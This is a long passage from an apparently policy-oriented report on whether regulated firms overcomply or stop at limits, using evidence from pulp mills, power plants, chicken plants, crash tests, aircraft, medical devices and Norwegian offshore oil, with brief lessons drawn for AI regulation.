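A mill that discharges a third of its limit still has reason to care when another mill is fined, partly because of how mills clean their water. They rely on microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and the mix of nutrients, and many of the treatment basins are outdoors. A mill that is usually well below its limit can therefore exceed it in a bad month. Mills whose median discharge was below 50% of the limit accounted for about half of the violations for organic waste and about 60% of those for solids. A wide safety margin of the kind calculated in the previous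 section is therefore sensible, and it should widen when a violation becomes more likely to bring a fine.

Shimshack and Ward tested this explanation by using the month-to-month variation in each mill's discharges to estimate how much a slightly higher discharge target would add to its expected fines. Mills with a larger estimated increase cut organic waste by more after another mill was fined. The same test failed for solids, because variation in a mill's solids did not predict how much it cut them. But mills at greater risk of breaking the organic waste limit also cut solids by more, probably because the same treatment removes both.

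Shimshack and Ward conclude that ordinary economic incentives, rather than corporate goodwill, drive these changes. A manager learns nothing new about the local river or what customers want from a fine on a mill elsewhere in the state, so it is hard to see why the fine would make anyone more public-spirited. But Shimshack and Ward say they did not try to explain why the average discharge is persistently so low. It is more than 60 points below the limit, and a change of 2.4 points is small by comparison. Goodwill, pressure from neighbours or generous permits could account for much of the rest of the gap.

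Fear of punishment may not explain even the changes. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 firms in eight industries for a paper in the proceedings of another EPA workshop, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). They described a serious penalty imposed on a similar firm in the same state less than two years earlier. Only 42% of firms recognised the case, although 89% could remember some penalty against another firm. Hearing about such cases had led 63% to act, they said, for example by reviewing their environmental programmes or retraining staff. Yet firms that knew of more penalties didn't see a much greater risk of punishment. The researchers concluded that penalties work mainly by reminding firms to check their routines and reassuring them that competitors who cheat get caught.

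If they are right, a fine affects a compliant mill more by prompting it to inspect its equipment than through fear of punishment. Either way, how far the mill stays below its limit depends on the regulator continuing to enforce that limit.

Penalising other plants may also have a weaker effect outside the paper industry. Dietrich Earnhart reports in EPA's proceedings on chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, many of which also discharged less than their limits allowed. Their discharges of organic waste fell when federal courts penalised other chemical plants more often, but rose when EPA imposed administrative penalties on other plants more often. The frequency of either kind of penalty had no clear effect on discharges of solids.

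### Power plants that removed exactly 90%

The best evidence for a ceiling effect comes from scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power plants. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas. Plants with very low emissions had to remove only 70%.

The 1990 amendments repealed the 90% requirement and replaced it with a market. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed an allowance for every ton they emitted. They could sell spare allowances, so they had a financial reason to keep cutting emissions instead of stopping at a fixed percentage.

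Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared the scrubbers that plants installed under each system. Of 41 scrubbers under the 1977 rule, 18 removed exactly 90% of sulfur dioxide and only seven removed more. The other 16 removed less, but 14 of them were at plants that had to remove only 70%. Of 26 scrubbers that started operating in 1990 or later and were not subject to the older rules, 19 removed at least 95%.

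Inventors seem to have responded to the same incentives. American inventors applied for more patents on controlling sulphur dioxide before 1990 than afterwards, although economists generally expect markets to encourage more invention than fixed requirements do. Popp suspected that the kind of invention had changed, and checked whether patents had made scrubbers more effective or only cheaper.

To do this, he built a measure of the knowledge available in each year from all the relevant US patents since 1900. A patent counts for little at first, because an invention takes time to spread, and it fades later as better ones replace it. In his main version, a patent granted *s* years ago has the weight

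*e*^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − *e*^(−0.25(*s*+1))),

where the first part is the fading and the second the spreading. The weight peaks after about four years. Popp then estimated how this stock of knowledge affected 180 scrubbers, allowing for the rules each plant faced, the price of low-sulphur coal and other differences.

| | Patents from before 1990 | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one patent on the share of sulphur dioxide removed, after four years | 0.0003 percentage points (not statistically significant) | 0.024 percentage points |
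| Yearly saving in a scrubber's running costs from one patent, after four years | $4,077 | $6,445 |

A single patent had little effect, but inventors produced around 70 a year. At that rate, each year's patents before 1990 eventually cut a scrubber's running costs, which averaged about $3 million, by nearly a tenth, but barely changed the share of sulphur dioxide it removed. Each year's patents in the 1990s raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points and also cut costs.

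The research behind the older inventions seems to have gone into saving money rather than removing more sulphur. Popp tested whether those inventions could have removed more but went unused until it paid to use them. He assumed that inventions spread far more slowly, so that patents from the late 1970s would have their greatest effect in the mid-1990s, when trading began. Even under that assumption, those patents had almost no effect on sulphur removal.

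The comparison has weaknesses. It includes only 26 scrubbers from the 1990s, when plants had other ways to comply. Switching fuels, mainly to low-sulphur coal, accounted for 55% of the reduction in emissions in 1995. Plants that still chose scrubbers probably found it worthwhile to remove a lot of sulphur, so they would have wanted effective models anyway. The 1990 law also offered extra allowances to plants whose equipment removed at least 90%. The law was stricter overall too, with a national cap at roughly half of 1980 emissions in its second phase, so Popp can't cleanly separate the effect of trading from that of a tougher target.

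A fixed limit can also encourage more effective technology if existing equipment can't meet it. Yeh, Rubin and colleagues (2005), in *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, studied patents for controlling nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants. Better burners reduce these emissions by 30–60%, while a catalyst in the exhaust can remove 70–90%. Japan in the 1970s and Germany in the 1980s introduced limits strict enough to require exhaust treatment, and patents for it surged in each country at around the same time. US plants could meet the more modest limits of the 1970s with improved burners, and American patenting showed no similar surge. Yeh and colleagues don't claim that the timing proves cause. American patenting didn't surge after the United States tightened its limits in the 1990s either, but by then plants could buy equipment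 already developed in Japan and Germany.

The 90% rule was demanding when Congress wrote it. Scrubbers' effectiveness rose through the 1970s and levelled off once new ones could reliably reach 90%. A demanding limit therefore seems to lead researchers to work on effectiveness until the technology can meet the limit, and then on reducing cost.

### How both findings can be true

A paper mill pollutes less than its permit allows partly so that a bad month won't put it over the limit. This gives it a reason to aim for a third of the limit, but not to pay for research into a process that would reach a tenth of it.

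A scrubber's removal rate, in contrast, depends mostly on which model the plant buys. A plant that needs to remove 90% of a pollutant, and knows that a model will do so, gains nothing from paying for one that removes 95%. Manufacturers have no reason to develop the better model if nobody will pay for it. So a firm can emit well below its limit this year while its industry makes little effort to find out how much lower emissions could go.

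The second problem may matter more over several decades. Under the Clean Air Act, the government based its standards for new plants on the best "adequately demonstrated" technology and had to review them every four years. If inventors work only on cutting costs, regulators will find cheaper equipment at each review but nothing that would justify a stricter standard, so a limit can hold back the progress they would need to tighten it. Cheaper equipment is still valuable because it makes it easier to extend the same standard to more plants. But Popp points out that unless electricity prices fall, most of that benefit goes to the companies, while everyone nearby benefits from cleaner air.

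He also mentions the ratchet effect as a possible reason for the lack of progress before 1990 but doesn't test it. Scrubbers would cluster at exactly 90% whether companies feared a stricter standard or merely saw no reward for exceeding the existing one.

### Why pulp mills did more than small trucking firms

Enforcement explains only a few percentage points of the mills' margin, so something else must keep some mills far below their limits. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) looked for other causes at 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Washington and Georgia. At the nine mills where they could compare discharges with permits, discharges averaged 38% of the limit for organic waste and 36% for solids, close to what Shimshack and Ward found in their much larger sample. But individual mills ranged from 18% to 85%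 of the limit for organic waste.

The strictness of the regulator didn't explain why some mills polluted more than others. American regulators punish more readily than those in the other countries, but American mills were as likely to be in the dirtier half as in the cleaner half. Mills with tighter permits didn't reliably pollute less either. The correlation between a mill's limit and its discharge was 0.46 for organic waste and 0.30 for solids. With so few mills, neither was statistically significant.

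Pressure from neighbours mattered more. Two of the mills are in Washington state, under the same laws and agencies. One is on the waterfront of a sizeable city, in view of office workers and commuters. Its environmental manager met local activist groups two or three times a month, and the company invited them to its permit negotiations. The other is the main employer in a small town far from any large city, and activists seldom asked about it. The small-town mill discharged almost four times as much organic waste as the city mill, even after the researchers adjusted for a dirtier process it used for part of its production. Managers at several mills said they needed a "social license", meaning they had to satisfy the public as well as the regulator.

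Managers also differed in how they responded to such pressure. Before analysing the pollution figures, Kagan and colleagues rated each mill's management on its commitment to environmental goals. These ratings correlated strongly with the mills' environmental performance (0.76 for organic waste). Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s also tended to be cleaner at the end of the decade, perhaps because they could afford better equipment. These correlations are suggestive at best, because the study covered few mills and the researchers chose some of them for their good or bad reputations. The interviews give more convincing detail about how the pressures worked.

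Customer demand could push a pulp mill below its permitted limits, but it could also stop the mill from going further. One mill in Georgia cut its chlorine compounds far below those of the other American mills because European customers worried about dioxin in nappies. A mill in British Columbia spent $1 billion on new facilities and bleached pulp without any chlorine, but the paper was cream-coloured and cost more. Too few customers wanted it, so the mill went back to using some chlorine. *Environmental Compliance*, a study covering several kinds of pollution and waste, found no evidence that green consumers lead firms to do more than the rules require, but some evidence that firms do so for strategic reasons.

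The same three researchers, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, later studied an industry where they expected social pressure to be weak. For *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009), they visited 16 small and medium-sized trucking firms in California and Texas in 2006. New diesel engines had to meet strict federal standards, but no law yet made these firms replace their old ones, and a new truck could cost $150,000. Emissions still varied more than twentyfold between firms, because some bought newer trucks, drove more slowly or avoided idling their engines.

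Almost none of this had to do with the environment. Firms that made long trips bought newer trucks because a breakdown far from home is expensive. (The correlation between the share of long trips and the share of newer trucks was 0.7.) They limited speeds to save fuel, and all of them bought the cheapest legal diesel. No community or environmental group had ever singled out any of these firms over emissions. Only two of the 16 people interviewed mentioned lung disease as a health effect of trucking, and one mentioned cancer. Since nobody was trying to reduce pollution as such, the improvements sometimes worked against each other. Firms with the newest trucks weren't always the cleanest, because on long trips their drivers slept in the cab with the engine running.

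No emissions limit applied to the trucking firms' existing trucks, so their behaviour doesn't directly test for a ceiling effect. It does show how firms act when the fourth premise of the argument for a ceiling effect holds. Without neighbours, activists or customers who cared about the exhaust, a firm reduced pollution only when this also saved it money. Large firms with famous names, such as UPS and FedEx, had taken costly steps to cut truck emissions that no rule required. Overcompliance seems to depend on a firm being both visible to the public and rich enough to pay for it.

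Looking back on that research, Thornton and colleagues write that even the pulp mills rarely made large, expensive improvements unless a demanding rule already applied or was on its way. Once they had started, they often did more than the rule required. Neighbours and committed managers added to improvements that the law had prompted, but seldom started them. This gives little reason to expect firms to keep improving under a limit that never changes.

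### The US rule against letting clean air get worse

None of these studies shows firms increasing their pollution because the law allows it, but American environmental law has had to deal with that possibility. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to set national limits on the concentration of pollutants such as sulphur dioxide in the air. In many rural areas, the air was already far cleaner than these limits. If there were no other rules, new power plants and factories could move in until the air there was as dirty as the national limits allowed.

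The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, to prevent this. It argued that the Act's stated purpose was to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, so EPA couldn't approve state plans that let clean air deteriorate significantly. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), a federal court in Washington agreed. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1973, which left the decision in force. Congress then wrote the principle into the 1977 amendments as "prevention of significant deterioration".

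The amendments limit how much pollution can rise above an area's existing level. For sulphur dioxide, they let the yearly average in most clean areas rise by no more than 20 micrograms per cubic metre. An area that started at 10 could therefore go only to 30, although the national health limit was 80. National parks and large wilderness areas were allowed a much smaller increase.

The air can get worse this way without any firm becoming careless, because each new plant adds pollution even if it meets every rule that applies to it. A limit on how much total pollution may rise can prevent this in a way that limits on each source can't. But polluters can use up the whole permitted increase, and the limit does nothing to make already clean air cleaner.

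The 1977 amendments therefore added a duty that applies however clean the air is. To get a permit, a major new source has to use the "best available control technology" for each pollutant. According to Popp, states at first weighed environmental benefits against energy use and economic effects largely as they saw fit, and could reject a more stringent technology if it cost significantly more or threatened local jobs. In 1987 EPA reversed the order of the analysis. The applicant now had to start with the most stringent control available and could move down to the next only by showing that the first was technically or economically infeasible. The duty applied when a company built something new, so a plant that already had its permit didn't have to repeat the analysis whenever a better technology appeared.

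## Do makers of food, cars and aircraft stop at the safety standard?

Chicken slaughter is a better place to look for drifting than paper mills or power plants, because American chicken plants' test results got worse for several years under a limit that most already met. Raw chicken often carries *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) limited how many of a plant's carcasses could test positive for it.

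### A limit of 12 carcasses in 51

Inspectors took 51 samples from each plant over several weeks, usually once a year. The plant passed if no more than 12 tested positive for *Salmonella*. The agency derived this limit from an earlier national survey, which had found the bacteria on 20% of young chickens. A plant with that average rate would have an 80% chance of passing (FSIS, *Salmonella Verification Sample Result Reporting*, 2006).

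A sample can overstate a plant's true rate by chance, so a plant had to do better than average to pass reliably. If each carcass is an independent draw, a plant with a true rate of 16% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would almost never fail. The rule therefore gave plants a reason to keep some margin but hardly any reason to go below 10%.

Failing didn't have severe consequences either. A plant that failed had to take corrective action and be tested again. After three failures in a row it faced tougher measures, but it could keep producing. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency couldn't shut a plant down by withdrawing its inspectors over poor *Salmonella* results. The agency also published results only for the industry as a whole, so buyers couldn't tell an excellent plant from one that barely passed. *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella*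 (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017) argues that plants therefore had an incentive to invest only enough in food safety to meet the requirement.

Ollinger and Bovay, in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, also note that the limit depended on the industry's own performance and could fall only if contamination fell. Plants that preferred a lax limit therefore had a reason not to improve. This is the ratchet effect across a whole industry. But there were about 185 plants, so a single plant would have gained little by not improving.

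Many plants had a stronger reason to exceed the standard. Around 2000, about two-thirds had contracts with buyers that required more than the government did. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box, for example, introduced its own food-safety system after an outbreak in the early 1990s nearly bankrupted it. Plants with such contracts tended to have less *Salmonella*.

### Worse results under the same limit

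The rule worked at first. Ollinger and Bovay cite an estimate that by 2000 it had cut *Salmonella* illnesses from chicken by 190,000 a year. Then results got worse. Ollinger and Bovay put the share of positive samples in 2000 at 9% in one place and 7% in another, and at 14% in 2005. FSIS's *Salmonella Verification Sampling Program* (2008) reports a steady rise from 11.5% in 2002 to 16.3% in 2005.

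If every plant counts equally, the average stayed at about 12% from 2001 to 2006, so the rise is less clear. The agency tested larger and worse-performing plants more often, so part of the increase in the overall share may reflect which plants it tested.

Ollinger and Bovay also write that 40% of plants had at most half the permitted number of positives, while another 40% failed. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their data, which contain far fewer failures, but it might count every plant that failed at least once. The table shows the share of yearly plant results in each band, calculated from their counts.

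| Years | Half the limit or less | Between half and the full limit | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–03 | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 2004–05 | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| 2006–07 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 2008–10 | 89% | 10% | 2% |

Between the first two periods, chicken plants' results moved out of the best band and towards the limit, as they would if plants were drifting. The limit allowed this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because beef and hog plants improved under limits that the agency had set in the same way, and it kept their individual results private too. Over 2000–05, the share of positive samples fell by 59% in ground beef, by 72% in steers and heifers, and by about half in cows and hogs. Something else must have differed. The beef industry, for instance, had tightened its controls against a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and measures against one gut bacterium can reduce others.

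### The threat to name plants

In February 2006 the agency announced that it would sort plants into three categories. The legal limit stayed at 12 positives in 51 samples. Category 1 plants had no more than half that number, Category 2 plants had more than half but met the limit, and Category 3 plants exceeded it. The agency would do fewer tests at Category 1 plants and more at the others. It said it would consider further action if, after a year, about 90% of the plants making a type of product weren't in Category 1, and it favoured publishing results under each plant's name.

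By the end of June 2007, only 72% of chicken plants were in Category 1. In March 2008, the agency began naming those in Categories 2 and 3 on its website. The share of positive samples fell to about 5% by 2010.

Ollinger and Bovay studied this decline using 1,361 yearly results from 185 plants between 2000 and 2010. They compared each plant with itself over time and adjusted for recalls, news coverage of *Salmonella*, chicken prices and the long-term trend. After the 2006 announcement, while publication was still only a threat, the share of positive samples fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. It fell by another 3 to 5 points after the naming began in 2008.

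Ollinger and Bovay also checked how often plants met hypothetical limits of four, two and one positives, all below the new line of six. Plants became 23 to 37 percentage points more likely to meet these limits after 2006, and a further 13 to 27 points more likely after 2008, so they weren't just gathering right under six. They seem to have overcomplied even with the half-limit, but much of this could be a safety margin. The next table compares the industry's actual results with the underlying rate of positives at which a plant would pass about 95% of the time.

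| Line the plant has to meet | True rate that passes 95% of the time | Share of samples positive |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 51 (limit from 1996) | 16% | 14% in 2005 |
| 6 of 51 (to stay off the list) | 6.5% | about 5% in 2010 |
| 5 of 51 (limit from 2011) | 5% | 3.6%, average for 2009–14 |

In each case the industry's average was slightly below the rate a cautious plant would aim for. This suggests that plants aimed to stay a sensible margin below the threshold that mattered to them, which was the legal limit before 2006 and the cutoff for staying off the list afterwards. The match may be partly luck, because plants differed widely and some had no positives at all.

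### How much of the fall came from naming

The study had no control group, because the agency inspects all but the tiniest plants and its policy covered them all at once. Ollinger and Bovay used hog and ground-beef plants as a comparison and found that the agency's announcements had no effect there. They call this evidence only suggestive, because those industries use different technology and their results were already on different trends. The 2006 notice also threatened to publish results for any type of product that missed the target, so hog and beef plants faced the threat too.

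Other things changed for chicken plants in 2006 too. The agency began sending plants each test result as soon as it was available, and it published a guide to controlling *Salmonella* in poultry. As a reward for an industry that consistently stayed at or below half its limit, the agency said it might let plants study whether they could safely run their slaughter lines faster. Ollinger and Bovay's model can't separate these changes from the threat of publication. The agency warned in 2008 that it had started to test plants with poorer control more heavily, which made comparisons with earlier years uncertain. But that change would probably have raised the share of positive tests, so it doesn't explain the fall.

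Ollinger and Bovay infer that closer supervision improves plants with poor records and publicity improves better ones, perhaps because the worst plants sell to buyers who care less about *Salmonella*. After the agency said in 2004 that it would supervise poor performers more closely, the share of positives fell by about 5 percentage points at plants with poor records and rose by nearly 6 at plants with good ones. When the naming began in 2008, the share fell by 4 to 6 points at plants with good or middling records but didn't change significantly at those with poor records.

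The first half of that inference is doubtful. Ollinger and Bovay grouped the plants by their results before 2004. Some of those good and poor results were due to luck, so we would expect the two groups to move closer together even if the agency had done nothing. The same problem affects the 2017 report's estimate that the odds of a failing plant improving the following year were 49 to 1. The response in 2008 is harder to explain as luck, because only the plants with good records improved.

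### The stricter limit of 2011

The fall in contamination persuaded the agency that it could lower the limit. In July 2011 it cut the permitted number of positives from 12 to five, and the half-limit from six to two. Good results had led to a stricter limit, as a plant worried about the ratchet effect would have feared, but that prospect hadn't stopped the industry from improving. When it lowered the limit, the agency also stopped naming plants that met the limit but missed the half-limit.

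In *Salmonella Control in Chickens*, Ollinger, Lim and Evans tested the effect of the new limit using 571 yearly results from 164 plants between 2009 and 2014. They sorted the plants into five groups, from best to worst, by their results from 2007 to 2011. Only the second-worst group improved, by 3.6 percentage points, and this estimate is weakly significant (at the 10% level).

The three best groups already averaged less than half the new limit and didn't change significantly, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. The worst group is harder to explain. Its plants averaged 11% positive, above the new limit of 9.8%, but they didn't change significantly either. Ollinger and colleagues suggest that, with no formal penalty from the agency, ignoring the limit may have been cheaper than meeting it, or that some customers preferred chicken without antibacterial rinses.

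They also found that the gap between the worst and best groups of plants shrank from 13.3 percentage points in 2008–09 to 2.8 in 2012–14, and they think regulation may have contributed. But they ranked the plants using the 2008–09 results, which exaggerates the earlier gap.

FSIS's current directive, *Performance Standards Salmonella Verification Program for Raw Poultry Products*, still allows five positives in 51 samples. A plant that exceeds half that limit gets a warning at its weekly meeting with inspectors, but the agency takes no further action at that point.

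Cleaner test results did not bring a matching fall in illness. Infections from chicken have held steady for several years, according to Ollinger, Lim and Evans. The limit counts every strain of *Salmonella* equally, although some seldom make people ill. Between 2000 and 2005, the number of times a year that inspectors found Enteritidis, a strain that often makes people ill, more than quadrupled. A plant can therefore do well on the test without making its chicken much safer to eat.

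### Cars that protected only the driver

Crash tests are a clearer example of makers improving what an evaluator measures and neglecting what it doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates new cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its ratings have no legal force, but manufacturers want good ones because buyers consider them.

In 2012 the institute introduced the "small overlap" test, in which only a quarter of a car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. The test imitates clipping a tree or another car, and the impact misses the main structure that absorbs a frontal crash. The institute ran it only on the driver's side. In response, 13 manufacturers quickly strengthened 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

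For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, the Toyota RAV4, the door came open and the structure was pushed in up to 13 inches further than on the driver's side. In the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

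With the bumper covers removed, the RAV4 and the Rogue were visibly different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still held up much worse on the passenger's side. The institute thinks Subaru and Mazda probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only.

Some of the difference has innocent causes. The steering column and pedals need supports that also brace the driver's footwell, and the small gaps in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The institute had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner, which was reasonable because people often drive alone. Seven models are also a small sample. None of the results suggests that passengers were less safe than before 2012, but they missed out on much of the improvement.

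Results from an older test make it more likely that the rating caused the difference. In the "moderate overlap" test, 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. The RAV4 and the CR-V both did well when the institute ran this test on the passenger's side. Manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate test on that side. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so nobody was checking how the passenger's side performed in it.

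The institute began rating passenger protection in 2017. By April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests had earned a good rating for it, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). The institute had also made a good or acceptable rating a condition of its highest award.

By 2016, no car had scored below the top rating of good on the moderate overlap test for more than four years, so manufacturers could no longer use the rating to stand out. The institute got further improvement by adding a different, harder test. An approved level for AI would have the same two weaknesses if it covered only some dangers, such as biological weapons, and gave developers no credit for doing better than required.

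### An aircraft that met the rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX as compliant with its safety standards in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee treated the two crashes of a compliant plane as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

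The committee's account doesn't fit well with the idea that Boeing reduced the risk to the permitted level and then stopped, because crashes of this kind should then have been extraordinarily rare. The safety case depended on the bad assumption that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as easy for existing 737 pilots to fly. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

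The regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and it approved the aircraft without fully understanding MCAS. The true risk was therefore well above what the approval implied. This problem arises when a firm controls its own risk estimate. A stricter limit wouldn't have solved it, because the same assumption about pilots could have made the aircraft appear to meet that limit too.

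### Medical devices that approval protects from lawsuits

None of these products had the protection from lawsuits that makes an approved level most likely to weaken safety, but some medical devices have it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires premarket approval for most devices in Class III, its highest-risk class, and makers have to supply clinical evidence to get it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by 8 to 1 that this approval bars many lawsuits under state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, these include claims of negligent design, testing or manufacturing, to the extent that they would impose requirements different from or beyond the FDA's.

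Researchers could compare device safety before and after *Riegel* created a compliance defence, but no sound study seems to have measured whether approved devices became less safe as a result. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) comes closest. It found that after the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, which suggests that manufacturers responded to the immunity. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with some of the liability having shifted to them. But a rise in approvals of riskier types of device doesn't show that any given device became more dangerous, and patients may have benefited from the additional treatments.

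Changes in the opposite direction provide better evidence. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied types of medical device, such as ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from Class II (moderate risk) to Class I (lower risk). Their makers no longer needed FDA clearance for new products, but they lost the protection from lawsuits that courts often gave makers of Class II devices in the 1990s. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones whose class didn't change at the time, and found that serious adverse events fell significantly after the move.

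Two further results suggest that liability was part of the reason. The improvement came mostly from larger firms, which have more to lose in court. And when the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I after their makers had already lost the defence, safety didn't detectably change.

Moves from Class III to Class II left the legal protection in place. Adverse events rose slightly after these moves, but the increase was not statistically significant. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* described the results for these moves in an earlier version of the paper as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. These results are not evidence for or against the liability explanation.

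Along with the change in liability, the number of new companies entering the market for the reclassified Class II devices rose by 72%, and competition or better designs might also have made the devices safer. These were mature, fairly low-risk products whose ways of failing were well understood. Rogers argues that reclassifying a device while people are still discovering how it can fail may increase risk. Frontier AI models are much closer to that early stage, so the finding is a reason to be wary of liability shields but a poor argument for removing government checks.

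## Do employers and offshore operators stop at their risk limits?

Norway's offshore oil industry has worked under numerical risk limits for more than forty years, and the companies choose most of the limits themselves. The safety regulator issued the first limit in 1981, a year after the *Alexander Kielland*, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized and killed 123 people. Designers had to keep the yearly probability of losing a platform's main safety functions, such as its escape routes, below 1 in 10,000 for each of nine types of accident and below 1 in 1,000 for all nine combined.

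Since 1991 each operator has also had to define its own "risk acceptance criteria" for its workers, the environment and people outside the industry, and use risk analysis to show that it meets them. Each criterion is thus an approved level that the company chose itself. The regulations also require operators that meet their criteria to keep reducing risk as far as possible, a version of ALARP.

### A check instead of a search

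Critics of the Norwegian system think it encourages companies to check a design against a limit when they should be looking for a better design. Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, proposed doing without pre-set criteria. They thought the industry could do better by choosing safety measures for their cost-effectiveness, broadly defined.

Fifteen years later, the regulator paid for an evaluation of the system. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria") that numerical criteria generally don't encourage companies to reduce risk beyond the minimum. They write that most criteria are trivial to meet, so analysts spend their time checking designs that are obviously acceptable.

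This is expert judgement. The six researchers and consultants reviewed the literature and drew on their experience of the industry, but they didn't measure whether platforms with stricter criteria had fewer accidents. Aven had been arguing against such criteria since at least 2005. The regulator had also made one of the main criticisms before the work began, writing in its invitation to tender that many analyses compare a design with criteria it clearly meets, and that companies use them largely for "trivial" verification. The regulator and the evaluators may well be right, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

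The evaluation's account of how risk is checked is more persuasive. A consultancy usually analyses the risk while an engineering contractor designs the platform. The results go to the contractor for approval and then to the operator, but the important decisions may already have been made by the time they arrive. If the calculated risk is within the limit, the team then starts to list further safety measures, as the ALARP duty requires. Many of these would have been cheap at the start of the project but are expensive to add to a finished design, so the team rejects them as unreasonable. Part of the problem is therefore the timing of the analysis, which could persist even without the criteria. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that some projects now put risk analysts on the design team, and that both analysts and project managers find the analysts' advice more useful as a result.

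A numerical limit can also hide a decision from the people who are supposed to make it. Risers are the pipes that carry oil and gas between the seabed and a platform, and a fire on one can spread to the others. The calculated risk therefore rises with the number of risers. Suppose the risk is just below the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year with six risers and above it with seven. The operator will then add fire protection to a platform with seven risers but not to one with six. No manager decided that seven was a sensible threshold, and few managers could find that threshold in the calculations.

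Adding a safety measure sometimes raises the calculated risk. Extra shut-off valves can make maintenance safer, because workers have fewer steps to perform in the right order to avoid a leak. But the standard method counts every valve as another possible leak source, so a company that focuses on the calculated risk has a reason to leave the extra valves out.

Abrahamsen and colleagues also describe a case in which a limit helps. A project team is under pressure to finish a platform cheaply and won't be there when it operates. Safety engineers on the team can argue for a sturdier design by warning that the later explosion analysis might otherwise give a result above 1 in 10,000. The warning works because the result is uncertain and the design limit is strict enough that a project could fail it. The criteria for workers' safety rarely have this effect because companies have set them so generously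 that results seldom come close to the limit.

The evaluation cites one piece of more direct evidence, a study of 16 incidents between 2008 and 2015 that could have become major accidents. Investigators found that 53 safety barriers had failed. In 39 cases, the people involved knew that the barrier could fail but judged the risk low enough to continue. In the other 14, they overlooked the danger, although others in their organisation knew that the barrier was critical. Most of the failures therefore followed a decision to accept a known risk, which fits the criticism. But the study covered only incidents, so it can't show how often people made the same judgement and were right. It also doesn't show that a numerical criterion led them to that judgement.

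### Why companies choose loose limits

An operator must choose its risk criterion before it knows what meeting it will involve, and must then meet it whatever the cost. A loose criterion leaves more designs available, because a strict one might later force the operator to abandon a design that was good overall. Ersdal's presentation for the regulator, *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, summarises the evaluators' view that weak criteria are "the right choice from a business perspective".

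Abrahamsen and colleagues found few or no examples of operators tightening their criteria over time. They write that if an operator did, one could ask whether it was running its business rationally. A company can care a lot about safety and still see no advantage in binding itself to a lower risk limit, because it can make the same improvements without one and remain free to reverse them.

The second reason is that operators, like the developer in the worked example, bear only part of the losses from an accident, so they tend to set risk limits that suit their own losses rather than society's. Abrahamsen and Aven therefore argued in a 2012 paper that the authorities should set the limits. The EU's code for AI asks companies to choose their own, which leaves in place the problem that limits were meant to solve.

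A government won't necessarily choose a strict risk criterion. The 2020 evaluation points out that officials can't foresee all the consequences of an ambitious criterion either, and have to balance safety against other aims, so they may also settle for a weak one. It also warns that a strict criterion could reduce total safety, because meeting a very demanding reliability target for one safety system may use up money that would have prevented more accidents elsewhere. The evaluators give this as a possibility and don't report a case where it happened.

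### Deaths fell while the limit stayed the same

Accident figures are a rough test of the criticism. Vinnem, who co-wrote the 2005 proposal to do without criteria, replied to the evaluation in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* ("Should the Petroleum Safety Authority change its requirements for risk tolerance limits?"), which his own consultancy published in 2021. He reports that nearly all Norwegian operators use the same limit of 10 deaths per 100 million hours aboard for the average worker on a production platform. For someone who spends a third of the year offshore, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,400. For the most exposed group of workers, most companies allow 20 deaths per 100 million hours and one allows 25.

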